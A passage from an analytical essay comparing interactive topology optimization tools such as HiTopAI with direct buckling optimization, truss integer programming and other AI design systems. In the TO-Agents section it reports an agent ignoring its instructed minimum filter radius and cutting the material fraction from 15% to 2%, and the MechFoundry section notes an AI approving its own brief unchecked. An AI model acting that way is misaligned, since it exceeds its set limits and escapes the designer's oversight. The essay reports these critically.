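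Ferrari and colleagues tested the program on a compressed column. The lightest design that met their stiffness requirement had a buckling factor of 0.75. Optimizing for buckling raised it to 8.53, but the new design used slightly more material and was about 30% less stiff. When they limited the increase in compliance to 5%, the factor still reached 5.28, seven times the original. HiTop has no such limit, so the engineer learns how much stiffness a change has removed only after the rerun.

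### Hours of computing, and settings to tune

The column took 750 rounds and about 12,900 seconds, or three and a half hours, on a laptop. Solving the eigenvalue problem took 85% of that time, and solving KU = F took 6%.

The engineer also has to choose settings that plain stiffness optimization doesn't need. *Topology optimization with buckling constraints* (Prabha and Kumar, 2026) describes two of the difficulties. If ρ is too small, the formula represents the lowest factor poorly, and if it is too large, the optimizer may converge slowly or get stuck on an inferior design. Including too few buckling shapes can produce wrong slopes, while including too many wastes time. Researchers usually use 10 to 30.

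Another problem is that nearly empty elements can appear to buckle, even though a real structure would have no material there. Ferrari and colleagues reduced this artificial buckling by starting with a steeper projection and left better remedies to users. An engineer who gets such a setting wrong may find out only after hours of computing.

Stress constraints pose a similar difficulty, though they don't involve an eigenvalue problem. Every element needs its own stress limit, which would mean 14,400 limits for the L-shaped bracket on its 150 by 150 grid. Optimizers usually combine these limits into a single constraint with the same kind of smooth formula, so the engineer again has to choose how heavily the formula weights the worst value.

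### Seven hours against twenty minutes

Ha and Carstensen made their comparison on a short cantilever like Ferrari and Sigmund's two-bar example. The grid is again 90 by 210 elements, but material may fill only 15% of it.

| Method | Compliance | Buckling load factor | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary stiffness optimization | 11.08 | 0.004 | Not given |
| Direct buckling optimization | 11.32 | 0.02 | 420 minutes |
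| HiTop | 18.86 | 0.01 | 20 minutes |

Direct optimization raised the buckling factor fivefold, with a 2.2% increase in compliance. (The paper's text calls the factor "reduced", but the printed values rise.) In the HiTop run, the engineer marked the compressed lower bar and raised the filter radius there from 2 to 15. The final design had about half the buckling factor of the directly optimized one, and its compliance was 70% higher than the ordinary design's.

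HiTop achieved three-eighths of the improvement that direct optimization did. It raised the ordinary design's factor of 0.004 by 0.006, while direct optimization raised it by 0.016. Describing HiTop's result as half as good slightly overstates its benefit, because both final factors include the original 0.004. The share may be as low as a quarter, since the printed values are rounded and the text describes HiTop's factor as twice the original.

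A rough calculation shows why thickening a bar works less well than direct optimization. Suppose the structure stays as two solid bars that share a fixed amount of material. To double the buckling load, the lower bar must become 26% thicker, using material taken from the upper bar, which raises compliance by about 7%. A fivefold increase requires a bar 71% thicker, and compliance roughly doubles. Direct optimization avoided that rise in compliance by changing the layout. Ha and Carstensen describe its design as more complex, with more material in the lower half. In Ferrari and Sigmund's version of the problem, the lower bar became a small truss, which resists bending far better than a solid bar with the same amount of material.

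The same estimate suggests that HiTop lost much more stiffness than necessary. Doubling the buckling load should raise compliance by about 7%, but this run raised it by 70%. The likely cause is the radius of 15, which requires a member about 30 elements thick in the core of the ellipse. A bar that thick straight across the design space would use 2,700 of the 2,835 elements' worth of material available. A smaller radius might have raised the buckling load as much and left more material for the upper bar, but Ha and Carstensen report only this one attempt.

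The times are uncertain too. The 420 minutes don't include any tuning, since Ha and Carstensen used the program's recommended settings, and the 20 minutes don't include any failed choices of region. The 420 minutes also seem slow, because Ferrari and colleagues needed about half as long for the column, whose grid has six times as many elements. A different computer or number of rounds could explain the gap.

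Even so, the ranking of the designs stays the same. Ha and Carstensen conclude that a rigorous method "should be the preference" when an engineer has the computing power and can set up and tune the problem. They intended HiTop for people who can't meet those conditions. In 2026, Carstensen still thought there was room for both approaches.

I would weigh the engineer's time more heavily than the computer's. A seven-hour run can finish overnight, so the wait hardly matters for a part that a factory will make thousands of times, but it is a serious problem for an architect who wants to compare six layouts before a meeting.

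### Direct methods are getting faster

HiTop's speed advantage depends on how long the eigenvalue problem takes to solve, and researchers are reducing that time. Prabha and Kumar let the program decide in each round how many buckling shapes to include. It drops any shape whose influence is less than a billionth of the weakest shape's.

This also corrects an error that using a fixed number of shapes can cause. When two shapes have the same buckling load, any mixture of them is an equally valid solution, and the computer returns an arbitrary pair of mixtures. The slope is right if both are included, but if the fixed number includes only one, the slope depends on which mixture the computer returned. The error is usually small when the list is long, because the last shape then has little influence, but a longer list takes more time to compute.

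Prabha and Kumar measured the time spent computing eigenvalues in three tests. For a compressed column, it fell by 49%, from 9,130 to 4,635 seconds, and the final buckling load was slightly higher. For a plate hinged at two points, it fell by 45%, from 4,342 to 2,371 seconds. For a wall with an opening, it rose by 5% compared with using the usual 12 shapes. Several of the wall's buckling loads ended up almost equal, and closely spaced eigenvalues take longer to compute.

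The hinged plate is the most relevant test because its grid is the same size as the one in the 2023 comparison. If the remaining calculations take the same share of the conventional run as they did for Ferrari and colleagues' column, they would bring the faster run from 2,371 seconds (about 40 minutes) to a little over 50 minutes. The two problems are not identical, since Prabha and Kumar used a desktop computer, allowed 20% material, and minimized compliance subject to a buckling limit. Still, direct optimization at this size now seems to take about an hour rather than a working day. HiTop would then save about half an hour, and two wasted attempts would use up that time.

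Other methods reduce the work of solving the eigenvalue problem itself. Ferrari and Sigmund's *Towards solving large–scale topology optimization problems with buckling constraints* (2019) computes the buckling shapes on a coarser grid. The whole optimization then takes little more computation than ordinary stiffness optimization for several loads, even with millions of unknown movements. A coarse grid can miss the buckling of small parts, so Ferrari and Sigmund suggest reinforcing the design against it afterwards. *Efficient buckling constrained topology optimization using reduced order modeling*, by Dahlberg, Dalklint and colleagues, shrinks the problem by approximating the buckling shapes with a small set of basic ones. For the related problem of raising a structure's lowest vibration frequency, Qi, Zhao and Wang use a graphics processor and improve an approximate solution as the design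 evolves, so they don't have to solve the full eigenvalue problem in every round.

HiTop should keep its advantage longest on three-dimensional problems, at least for engineers with ordinary software. Ferrari and colleagues left a full three-dimensional version out of their program because Matlab's built-in tools would quickly become too slow.

A compromise between the two approaches would take less computing time. The eigenvalue problem takes a long time mainly because the program solves it hundreds of times. In the column example, one solution took about 15 seconds on a laptop. HiTop could solve it once, during the pause, and show the engineer which member would buckle first, as Ha and Carstensen recommended in 2023. An unfinished draft might produce some artificial buckling shapes, but the suggestion would at least reflect the loads, which are not an input to HiTopAI's image model.

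### Yes or no for every member

Buildability is harder to express in a density-based method because the algorithm adjusts thousands of small squares, and there are no members to count until a layout appears. Schemmer and Carstensen avoid this problem by designing trusses from a list of possible members. Their framework, which *Automation in Construction* published and Winn reported in June, handles materials and connections within the optimization.

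The user starts with a grid of possible joints. The program draws a candidate member between every pair and removes those that overlap. In the main example, a truss 8 metres wide and 6 metres high, 63 joints give 1,234 candidates. For each candidate i and material j, the program chooses a cross-sectional area A and a variable z that must be exactly 0 or 1. If z is 1, the member exists in that material. The rules for building then become simple inequalities. In effect they are:

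- Size: Aₘᵢₙz ≤ A ≤ Aₘₐₓz, so a member is either absent or within the allowed sizes.
- Material: the z values for one candidate add up to at most 1, so it can't be both timber and steel.
- Crowding: the z values of all members at a joint add up to at most the permitted number.
- Angle: if two members would meet too narrowly or cross between joints, at most one of them can have z = 1.

Schemmer told Winn that a part can't be "72 percent timber and 28 percent steel". The program minimizes embodied carbon, here the emissions from producing the structural materials, while keeping the forces balanced and the stress in each member within limits.

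Yes-or-no variables have no slopes to follow, so they need a different kind of solver. It temporarily allows fractions to work out the best result that a group of designs could achieve, and discards the group if it has already found a better design. Unlike SIMP, it can prove that no better design exists among the candidates, or that no design meets the rules.

In the main example, each joint could have at most six members, at least 22.5 degrees apart. Every member also needed a minimum area, larger for timber than for steel.

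| Truss | Embodied carbon, kg of CO₂ equivalent | Solving time |
|---|---|---|
| Steel, no building rules | 2,375 | 3 min 49 s |
| Steel, with rules | 2,392 | 5 min 25 s |
| Timber, no building rules | 1,891 | 3 min 36 s |
| Timber, with rules | No possible design | 5 min 14 s |
| Timber and steel, with rules | 2,163 | 15 h 14 min |
| Timber and steel, at most three timber members per joint | 2,196 | 79 h 5 min |

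For steel, making the design easier to build raised carbon by only 0.7%. The most crowded joint went from six members, some only 14 degrees apart, to four members at least 33.7 degrees apart. HiTopAI's user also widened the angles at a crowded joint, but had no guarantee of that result and no figure for the trade-off.

Without building rules, the solver produced a timber truss in which seven members met at each support, some 1.8 degrees apart. When the rules were added, it proved in five minutes that no all-timber design was possible on that grid of joints. An engineer working by trial and error could spend days looking for such a design.

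Allowing both materials brought the carbon 8 to 10% below that of the buildable steel truss, but the solving time rose from minutes to hours. Adding one more rule increased it from 15 hours to 79. These runs used a well-equipped MacBook Pro, and Winn reports that the researchers consider the method practical for most civil engineering firms. That seems fair for a small steel truss, but a firm using mixed materials would have to plan around run times that are hard to predict.

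Mixed materials also require an approximation. The force in a member depends on its area multiplied by its stretch, and the solver can't handle a product of two unknowns, so Schemmer and Carstensen replace the product with straight-line limits. In the two mixed trusses with building rules, the median error in the forces was below 5%. In an all-timber railway bridge, the median error was 26%, which is large enough that an engineer might have to resize members afterwards.

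The framework can also miss problems that its formulation leaves out, such as buckling. For example, a solid square steel bar 2 metres long with the minimum area of 10 square centimetres could carry 138 kilonewtons under the stress limit, but with hinged ends it would buckle at about 41. A hollow section would do better, and other researchers have added buckling constraints to similar truss methods. Until this framework has them, an engineer has to check the compressed members separately. The carbon total also leaves out the connections, so it doesn't reflect any carbon saved there by making joints simpler than the user's limits require. The team plans to build scaled-down structures to test the model's predictions.

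### What an engineer can write down

The optimization should handle a requirement if a computer can measure it on any candidate design and the engineer can set a limit before seeing one. Buckling under known loads, peak stress, the number of members at a truss joint and the smallest angle between them all meet both conditions. For these, direct optimization should be the default once the loads are settled and the design matters enough to justify the computing time. It controls the quantity the engineer cares about and limits the loss in other aspects of performance.

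A computer can simulate some behavior, such as how a structure collapses as it bends out of shape, but repeating the simulation in every round may take too long. In that case, it makes more sense to optimize a simpler measure, such as the linear buckling load, and run the full simulation on the few best designs.

Other needs have no agreed measure. An architect may dislike the proportions of a truss, or an experienced engineer may distrust a member without being able to explain why. A fabricator may object only after seeing a drawing. In these cases, a person has to look at a draft and respond. HiTop lets them do this quickly, provided that changing the thickness of something would help. If the engineer can then put the objection into numbers, such as "no joint with more than four timber members", it can become a constraint in the next project.

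HiTop also suits early design, when the loads and supports may soon change and make the result of a seven-hour optimization out of date. Both of HiTopAI's published demonstrations, however, concern needs that engineers can put into numbers. The bracket's 39% gain was in buckling load, which a direct method could have maximized. It is less clear that a direct method could have handled the crowded joint, because the truss framework can limit members and angles only in a structure made of separate bars.

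## How else can designers and AI work together on a structure?

With HiTopAI, the engineer makes the final decision on the region and its minimum thickness, and the optimizer works out the layout. Other recent systems divide these decisions differently. Some convert a preference or a written description into numbers for a solver. In Con-Struct, the person does all the designing and the AI asks questions, while Text2Structure3D generates a whole bridge from a sentence.

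### Preferences inside the calculation

A gridshell is a curved roof made from a lattice of bars, and its appearance usually matters as much as its weight. *AI-driven human-in-the-loop structural optimization of gridshells* (2026), a paper from Princeton, adds the designer's preferences to a search with several objectives. The method represents a roof as a set of adjustable numbers and uses an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly varies designs and keeps the better ones. Machine learning helps steer the search towards roofs that balance efficiency, sustainability and the designer's intent.

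A search with several objectives produces a Pareto front, the set of designs that can't be improved on one objective without getting worse on another. The front rarely contains only one design. Suppose three roofs weigh 10, 12 and 13 tonnes, and a designer rates their looks at 3, 8 and 7 out of 10. The 13-tonne roof isn't on the front, because it is heavier than the 12-tonne one and the designer likes it less. Another designer who rates the heaviest roof at 9, and the other two the same, would keep all three.

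In the user study, participants generated distinct Pareto fronts that matched their preferences. This confirms that the preferences affect the search, but different ratings lead to different fronts almost automatically, as the three roofs show. A harder test would mix roofs from several people's fronts and ask each participant to choose without knowing which were their own. The approach has a clear advantage over HiTopAI in that designers can compare how much performance they would lose with each preferred look before choosing, while a HiTopAI user learns how a change affects performance only after the rerun.

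Besides giving ratings, designers can express preferences by sketching or sculpting. *TO-Agents* summarizes a method by Li and colleagues in which designers score varied drafts and add hand-drawn sketches, and the software converts these into weights for the rest of the optimization. Another method lets designers sculpt a three-dimensional structure in virtual reality and set how closely the optimized design must resemble it.

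Tian, Qian and Yang (2026), in *Designer preference-driven topology optimization using a human-in-the-loop neural network*, object that each such form of interaction needs its own mathematics. Someone has to work out how a size limit affects the optimization, then do the same for a pattern or a hole. They propose a single formulation for all of these, built on a mask that marks the part of the design a request covers. In simplified form, the algorithm minimizes

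structural penalty + w × mismatch inside the mask

where w sets how much the request matters. A request for an opening and a request for a decorative pattern then differ only in the mask and in what the designer wants inside it.

The neural network here is used differently from HiTopAI's. In neural topology optimization, a network typically produces the densities, and the optimizer adjusts the network's internal numbers instead of each element's density. Backpropagation, the standard procedure for training neural networks, computes the necessary slopes automatically, so nobody has to derive them by hand for each new kind of request. Tian and colleagues control feature size through the number of neurons. A small network can generally draw only broad shapes, while a larger one can add finer detail. But a neuron count isn't tied to a location, so by itself it gives less precise control than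 HiTop's map of sizes.

Their method also adjusts the balance between the goals automatically, so the designer doesn't have to choose w. But the software then determines how much structural performance to give up for a pattern. With the sketching tool from Carstensen's group, the user instead sets a limit on how far the result may stray from the drawing.

Tian and colleagues report that their designs had better stress performance and linear buckling resistance in numerical experiments. They also report that the designs looked better, which only people can judge. The method also uses a multimodal AI model to turn the bare layout into a realistic concept image, which may help a client react to a proposal but isn't evidence of how well the structure performs.

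### One comment, then four revisions

*TO-Agents*, co-written by Faez Ahmed of the HiTopAI team, hands more decisions to software than HiTopAI does. The designer writes a technical description of the problem, looks at the first optimized design and makes one comment about its appearance, after which the system works alone. In the tests, the comment was always a request for more tree-like branching.

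A vision-language model, which can interpret pictures and text, examines the design from six sides and decides which solver settings to change. The solver then runs again with the new settings. A second model, from a different developer, scores the designs from 1 to 5, and the first model uses the scores to plan its next revision. After four revisions, another program prepares the highest-scoring design for 3D printing.

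The researchers ran this process ten times on a cantilever and ten times on a phone stand. For each object, six of the ten runs produced at least one design that satisfied the designer. When they withheld the pictures and the history of earlier attempts, only one of ten phone-stand runs succeeded. If the pictures and history made no difference, a result at least this favourable to them would occur by chance about 3% of the time, so this is fairly good evidence that they help, for such a small test.

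The agent also made mistakes that an experienced engineer would catch. In one run it raised the filter radius from 2 to 3.75 over three revisions, on the mistaken assumption that a larger radius makes members thinner, when it makes them thicker. The scores fell, and in the last revision the agent reduced the radius to 2.5 and produced a good design. In another run it proposed radii of 1.0 and 0.5, although its instructions set a minimum of 1.5.

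A more serious problem is how much the agent is allowed to change. In one successful phone-stand run, it cut the material from 15% of the design space to 2%. With that little material, bars in the same layout would stretch or shorten 7.5 times as much under the same load. A designer who asked for more branches might not expect the structure to lose most of its stiffness. HiTopAI can't cut material this way because it keeps the amount fixed.

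It is also unclear whether the second model can replace the designer's judgment. Four people and the model scored the same pictures. On the phone stand, the model's score matched a person's exactly in 32% of comparisons, while pairs of people matched each other in 40 to 66%. On the cantilever, the model matched a person in only 20% of comparisons, which is no better than chance given how often each gave each score. The model tended to give middling scores to designs that people rated poor. Asking the designer again after every revision would take more of their time, but it would avoid this problem.

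### From a written brief to a model

HiTopAI helps only after the engineer has set up the problem. Language-model agents start earlier, by converting a written request into a model that structural software can solve. The agents in *Agentic Large Language Models for Automated Structural Analysis of 3D Frame Systems* (2026) do this for building frames. They extract the grid lines, storey heights, supports and loads from the request, then write a script that builds the model in SAP2000, a commercial analysis program.

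*From topology-optimization brief to solver-checked release* (Yang and Wang, 2026) presents AgenticTO, a comparable system for topology optimization. The agent turns a brief into a specification that lists the dimensions, units, material stiffness, supports, loads, volume fraction and any regions that must stay solid or empty. The engineer can edit the same specification in a graphical interface. The specification identifies regions by their geometry, so a mounting face is still identified correctly when the grid changes.

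Before the solver runs, 13 fixed rules check the specification. They reject, for example, a part with no load on it or one whose supports leave it free to slide or spin. After running, the solver issues a certificate that its numerical result meets set standards.

These checks can't establish that the agent interpreted the brief correctly. Suppose an engineer wants a bracket's support to hold it up but let it slide sideways, and the agent fixes the bracket in both directions. The problem is still solvable, so the solver will find a good design for the wrong support. An agent could also add a sensible-looking but unrequested solid pad around a bolt hole, which changes how much material the design contains.

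Yang and Wang tested the system on 50 briefs of their own. A correct outcome was either the right specification or a refusal when the brief called for one. Tools for defining the geometry raised the number of correct outcomes from 37 to 44, but they also increased the number of wrong specifications the agent delivered as finished. The tools prevented some obvious failures, such as a cylinder of zero length, and the errors that remained looked like valid problems and passed all the rules.

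Letting the agent ask questions eliminated the main language model's remaining errors. But a program with access to the reference facts answered them, and Yang and Wang caution that the perfect score doesn't show how the system would perform with engineers. A real engineer might misunderstand a question or not yet know the answer. The agent also asked many questions about briefs that were already complete, which would soon annoy a busy user.

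The briefs were easier than many real requests because they already gave coordinates, volume fractions and element sizes. The two researchers also judged the results themselves. *Vibe Building* (2026) identifies a wider limitation: tests of language-model agents for structural analysis mostly check whether an agent reproduces a known answer. These tests are a fair measure of transcription, but they reveal little about whether an agent can help when several designs would be acceptable.

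Another weakness of AgenticTO is that its designs can have thinner members than the requested grid would allow. It solved every released design on a finer grid than the brief requested, and it measures the filter radius in elements. Halving the element width therefore halves the filter's real radius and allows members about half as thick. Yang and Wang disclose the change, but the engineer still receives a solution to a slightly different problem from the one in the brief.

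Some agents go beyond the set-up and redesign the part. In *AI agents can redesign engineering parts* (2026), a language model reads simulation results as text and proposes up to three new designs per round. Other software builds, simulates and scores each design. For a stent, the small mesh tube that holds an artery open, a design consists of about 1,650 values. The model can vary only what these values describe, so whoever defines them determines which shapes are possible.

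*MechFoundry* (2026) gives even the approvals to an AI operator, which responds at every point where a user would normally confirm a step. The operator also writes the brief, which states how the object is used, what holds it and how large the loads are. When the same kind of system writes and approves the brief, nobody outside it checks whether the problem matches what a person wanted. AgenticTO's rules missed this kind of mismatch.

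### An AI that asks questions

In *Con-Struct*, Vyas, Cheruku and Krishnamurthy (2025) took the opposite approach because they worry that engineers who let AI produce solutions will lose the ability to reason about them. In their tool, the person designs a flat structure by adding, moving, resizing and deleting nodes. The software connects the nodes with bars and displays the material used and the largest deformation, which it recalculates by the finite element method as the design changes.

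The designer can chat with GPT-4o, OpenAI's vision-language model, in a chat window. The model receives pictures of the current and previous designs, a plot of the stresses and an optimized solution for comparison. It is instructed to favour explanations, suggestions and questions over complete answers. One question might be why a node in the middle reduced the deformation. The designer can also ask for advice at any time.

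The study had 24 participants, mostly students. Half worked with the AI and half without it. They designed a cantilever and an L-shaped bracket, both based on examples in Ha and Carstensen's 2023 paper. They had up to 14 minutes for each and aimed for a structure that filled no more than half the space and deformed no more than an optimized design.

| Result | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
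| Met both targets, cantilever | 1 person | 0 people |
| Met both targets, bracket | 6 people | 3 people |
| Time spent designing, cantilever | 13.1 minutes | 8.6 minutes |
| Average score on ten comparison questions | 6.17 | 5.92 |
| Average uses of the reset button | 2.66 | 0.25 |

Vyas and colleagues found no significant difference in design performance. The AI group had a third less time to design the cantilever, partly because the tool locks the drawing during a conversation, so the comparison doesn't isolate the quality of the advice. With 12 people in each group, the study could also have missed a moderate benefit or harm.

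The comparison questions are a better guide to learning. Each showed two structures of equal mass and asked which would deform less. Guessing would average 5 out of 10, so neither group did much better than chance. People who had used the AI were more likely to explain their choices with terms such as "load transfer", but they didn't choose correctly more often.

The clearest benefit was lower extraneous cognitive load, meaning mental effort that doesn't contribute to the task. The AI group reported an average of 2.27, against 4.00 for the others. They also made fewer changes per minute on the cantilever, even excluding time spent chatting. Vyas and colleagues interpret this as more deliberate design, and the large difference in resets supports this reading.

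GPT-4o sometimes misread the stress plots or recommended removing connections that the structure needed. Participants could spot these mistakes quickly by watching the deformation figure after following its advice, while a HiTopAI user who accepts a bad ellipse finds out only after the rerun. But Con-Struct has no optimizer to rearrange the rest of the structure after a change, so the person has to find every improvement.

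### Generating a structure in one go

In *Text2Structure3D* (Bleker, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a person only writes a sentence describing a bridge's form and structure, and the model generates the bridge in three dimensions. The researchers intend it for early design, when architects are comparing ideas and engineers often haven't joined the project yet.

Bleker and colleagues trained a diffusion model on computer-generated bridges paired with written descriptions. The model starts with random noise and gradually refines it into a design. It represents a bridge as a graph of nodes and bars, so it doesn't need the skeletonization that HiTopAI's developers struggled with. For each bar, it also predicts the force density q, which is the force in the bar divided by its length.

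A generated bridge may look right while its forces fail to balance. The software therefore computes the leftover force at each node:

rᵢ = pᵢ + Σ qᵢⱼ(xⱼ − xᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the load on node i, xᵢ is the node's position, and the sum covers every node j that a bar connects to node i. In equilibrium, rᵢ is zero at every node that isn't a support.

Suppose a node carries 10 kilonewtons and hangs by two bars from supports 3 metres above it and 4 metres to either side. If the model predicts a force density of 1.5 kilonewtons per metre for both bars, they pull up with 2 × 1.5 × 3 = 9 kilonewtons, which leaves 1 kilonewton unbalanced. The software can fix this by raising the force densities to 1.67 or by lowering the node 33 centimetres. It adjusts both together, changing positions by at most 2 metres in each direction and force densities by at most 1 kilonewton per metre, until the leftover forces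 almost disappear. Bleker and colleagues report that small adjustments are usually enough, and an optional last step can remove any remaining imbalance.

Equilibrium is a necessary check, but a much weaker one than HiTopAI's. A bridge in equilibrium may still be too flexible, and its bars may be too weak or may buckle. The engineer also can't enter a load separately, because the software derives it from the geometry using the assumptions behind the training data. Some of the training bridges are funicular, meaning their shape suits a particular load, as a hanging chain's does. Such a shape may not balance a heavy vehicle at one end of the bridge.

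The error is easier to measure for generators that imitate topology optimization. TopoDiff's average compliance was 4.4 to 18.4% worse than that of conventional designs, depending on the supports. An engineer can find the actual compliance of one of its designs with a single finite element calculation, but would have to run the conventional method, at least on a sample of problems, to find out how much better an optimized design would have been.

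### How HiTopAI compares

HiTopAI handles a narrower range of requests than any of these systems. Its copilot suggests one region for one kind of change, and the system doesn't accept a written brief or a style preference. Among the other tools from Carstensen's group, HiTop 2.0 offers more size controls and the sketching tool accepts drawn patterns.

HiTopAI's main strength is that the optimizer solves the physics again after each choice, with the same loads, supports and amount of material. A poor suggestion can't leave the forces unbalanced, as a direct generator's first output might. *TO-Agents* also reruns a solver after each revision, but its agent can change the material limit. AgenticTO solves the physics just as thoroughly, but an undetected mistake in the specification carries through to the final design.

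The narrow scope also makes the AI's contribution easy to inspect. Ha and colleagues put an ellipse on the drawing, so an engineer can see at once which member it covers. A wrong support direction in a long specification is harder to notice. HiTopAI has weaker evidence from users, because nobody has yet run a comparison like Vyas and colleagues'.

| System | Input | Machine's role | Person's role | Evidence with real users | Physical check |
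|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiTopAI | Problem set-up, region and minimum thickness | Suggests a region and redesigns the structure | Corrects or rejects the region, sets the thickness | No group study | Full rerun for stiffness, separate analysis for buckling |
| Princeton gridshell framework | Design preferences | Searches for good trade-offs | Expresses preferences and explores the results | User study with distinct Pareto fronts | Structural efficiency is part of the search |
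| Tian and colleagues' method | Requests for features, patterns or material | Balances requests against structural performance | Specifies the requests | Numerical experiments | Stress and linear buckling |
| *TO-Agents* | Technical description and one comment | Changes solver settings and scores the results | Sets the problem and comments once | Four people rated pictures of designs | Solver reruns after each revision |
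| Con-Struct | Drawn structure and chat | Asks questions and gives advice | Designs the structure | 24 participants, half with AI | Deformation updates during design |
| AgenticTO | Written brief | Writes the specification and solves it | Writes the brief, can edit the specification | None, tested on its developers' briefs | 13 rules and a solver certificate |
| Text2Structure3D | Written description of a bridge | Generates the geometry and forces | Describes the bridge | Tests on computer-generated bridges | Forces must balance at every free node |

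## Would being asked make engineers trust and use these designs?

MIT said in its November announcement that HiTopAI asks people for feedback "to increase trust in machine-generated designs". Winn attributes the distrust partly to engineers seeing a design only once it is complete. Ha told Winn that engineers are "always very skeptical of computer programs", especially when the results look odd.

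More trust could mean that engineers feel more in control of a design, that they get better at telling sound designs from unsound ones, or that the structures become safer and so deserve more trust. Any of these can happen without the others. Suppose two of ten designs would buckle in use. An engineer who helped shape all ten and approves them all trusts them but has missed both bad ones, while a warier colleague who rejects five may have caught both. In the Con-Struct study, people who worked with the AI reported less wasted mental effort, but they were no better at picking the stiffer of two structures.

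HiTopAI gives engineers some control, and they very likely feel that they have it. The evidence that it improves their judgment or makes structures safer is much weaker. The bracket's higher buckling load is evidence about the safety of only one structure, and Ha and colleagues haven't tested anyone's judgment.

### What designers and engineers report

For *Generative Design* (2023), Saadi and Yang interviewed six people who use commercial generative design software, which produces optimized shapes from a designer's goals, loads and limits. Two were industrial designers, two worked in mechanical engineering and two in architecture. All had more than five years of design practice, but their experience with the software ranged from four months to over four years. Each spent about an hour explaining how they had designed a particular product, such as a robot chassis, a bracket or a large building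 structure.

All six designers described much the same routine. They set up the problem, looked at the results, changed the inputs and ran the software again, then picked a design and refined it by hand. One went through 37 rounds of inputs. The designers already influenced the outcome a good deal, but they did so by repeating whole runs.

One designer adjusted the set-up as carefully as possible and then "trusted at that point that [the design] was fine". Saadi and Yang conclude that designers may accept a result without fully understanding how the software reached it, because they have some trust in the tool and in their own set-up. This fits MIT's idea that involvement and trust go together, but it doesn't show that the trusted design was good.

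Another designer said that trial and error built confidence and understanding. Even when the software gave the right answer immediately, this designer liked changing the inputs to see what would happen. That habit is in tension with HiTopAI's aim of reducing the number of trials. A rerun that fails to improve the structure wastes several minutes, but a beginner can learn from it how the structure responds. An engineer who accepts the first ellipse will see fewer of these responses.

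The designers' own preferences didn't always favour performance. One rejected a result because a narrow neck in it looked "kind of suspicious", which is the sort of judgment HiTopAI is meant to capture. But another chose the much heavier of two designs partly because it looked "really cool".

Saadi and Yang recruited people through their own networks and referrals. They spoke only to users of the software, so their interviews can't explain why other engineers avoid it. Smith's *Barriers to the use of computational tools for embodied carbon reduction* (2023), an MIT thesis supervised by Carstensen, is more useful for that question. Smith surveyed 38 practising structural engineers in the northeastern United States, from 26 employers.

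In the survey, engineers considered case studies of three techniques and said whether they would use each one and why. They were most willing to use parametric design, in which an engineer varies a few dimensions and compares the results. They were less willing to use shape optimization, which adjusts the outline of a part, and least willing to use topology optimization. For all three, the biggest barrier was extra time or cost. For shape and topology optimization, the engineers also worried about whether anyone could build the designs and how robust they would be.

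Ha and colleagues describe the barriers as "time", "learning curve" and "too black-box", drawing on two surveys together. One is a 2024 article by Smith, Fang, Mueller and Carstensen, which appears to report the same research as the thesis. The other is a 2008 survey of the aerospace, car and steel industries.

HiTopAI addresses these barriers to different degrees. Adjusting an ellipse and entering a thickness are easy to learn, although the engineer still has to set up the loads and supports correctly. The pause also makes the algorithm a little less of a black box, since the engineer sees a draft and can influence what follows. But when the algorithm responds by deleting a member, the engineer gets no more explanation than before.

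The extra time is harder to judge because the preprint's 15 extra seconds are measured against conventional topology optimization. A structural engineer who now chooses a steel beam from a table doesn't run an optimization, so their extra time includes setting it up, running it, converting the result into drawings and doing additional checks. The builder may also charge more.

Robustness is a separate problem. Structural engineers generally use the word for a structure's ability to survive damage or an unexpected load without collapsing out of proportion to the cause. An algorithm that minimizes compliance for a given load isn't designed to keep a member that would matter only if another one broke. Thickening a member doesn't give the load another path if that member fails.

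Carstensen has emphasized different obstacles at different times. In June, she told Winn that "the problem lies in the lack of constructability of designs", and that people see them as too difficult to make and never try. In November, she described engineers' lack of influence as a big limiting factor, because they can't control undesirable features. These explanations are consistent if engineers use their influence to make designs buildable. In that case, buildable designs win them over, and a method that produced such designs without asking engineers anything might work just as well.

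Smith's sample of 38 engineers is too small to rank the barriers precisely. Even if they had been chosen at random, an answer given by half of them would have a margin of error of about 16 percentage points. Still, time and cost were the top barriers for every technique, and feeling consulted doesn't reduce either.

Engineers' attitude to AI in general seems to be less of an obstacle. *A Transformative Era*, published by the American National Council of Structural Engineers Associations (NCSEA), describes a survey in which almost 30% of respondents reported using AI tools weekly or daily, and about 67% were interested in adopting AI if they had the right tools and training. The uses of AI it lists include office administration as well as design optimization, so the figures don't show how many engineers would let an algorithm lay out a structure.

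### Changing a design after the optimizer has finished

Saadi and Yang interviewed the designer quoted in the preprint, who thickened members that looked too thin. Other interviewees rounded corners, smoothed surfaces or made a part symmetrical. These are ordinary design changes, but an optimized structure tolerates them less well than a conventional one.

Much of the experimental evidence that Carstensen's group cites comes from concrete. The group's early work included Jewett's 2018 master's thesis, *Design, Fabrication, and Testing of Plain Concrete Beams Using Topology Optimization*, and a 2019 paper by Jewett and Carstensen on building and testing optimized concrete beams. Ha and Carstensen cite the 2019 experiments to support their warning that differences in operating conditions, or changes made to simplify manufacturing, can seriously harm an optimized structure's performance.

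A single compressed member shows how a small change can do this. If the force P runs along the centre of a rectangular member with cross-sectional area A, the stress is P/A throughout. If someone straightens or shifts the member so that the force runs a distance e off-centre, the highest stress becomes

σ = (P/A)(1 + 6e/t)

where t is the member's thickness. In a member 60 millimetres thick, a shift of 10 millimetres doubles the highest stress and leaves the opposite edge with none. A larger shift puts that edge in tension. Plain concrete typically cracks in tension at around a tenth of the stress it can bear in compression, so an edit that is barely visible on a drawing could crack the member.

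Thickening a member can also cause trouble elsewhere, because stiffer parts carry more of the load. Suppose two identical parallel bars share a load of 20 kilonewtons equally. If an engineer doubles the cross-section of one, it takes two-thirds of the load, or 13.3 kilonewtons instead of 10. The stress in the thicker bar falls by a third, but the unchanged joints at its ends must carry 33% more force.

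HiTop and HiTopAI avoid part of this risk because they recalculate the whole structure after the engineer's change, whereas editing a finished shape leaves the rest of it as it was. As a bar gets thicker and takes more force, the algorithm can move material to the places that now need it while keeping the total within the limit.

The rerun doesn't remove the risk entirely. The algorithm minimizes compliance and sets no limit on stress, so it could still leave the joints in the example too weak. It also uses the same loads as before, so it offers no protection if the real loads differ. HiTopAI removes one reason for late changes, that a member looks too thin, but engineers will still have to change the design afterwards to turn a pattern of squares into smooth parts that someone can cut, cast or weld.

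Engineers can also make manual editing much safer by checking the part with finite element analysis, as one designer in Saadi and Yang's study did while moving material by hand. One such analysis takes far less computing than a full rerun and may reveal the overloaded joint. But in a rerun, the algorithm also looks for a suitable change to the rest of the structure, which the engineer would otherwise have to find.

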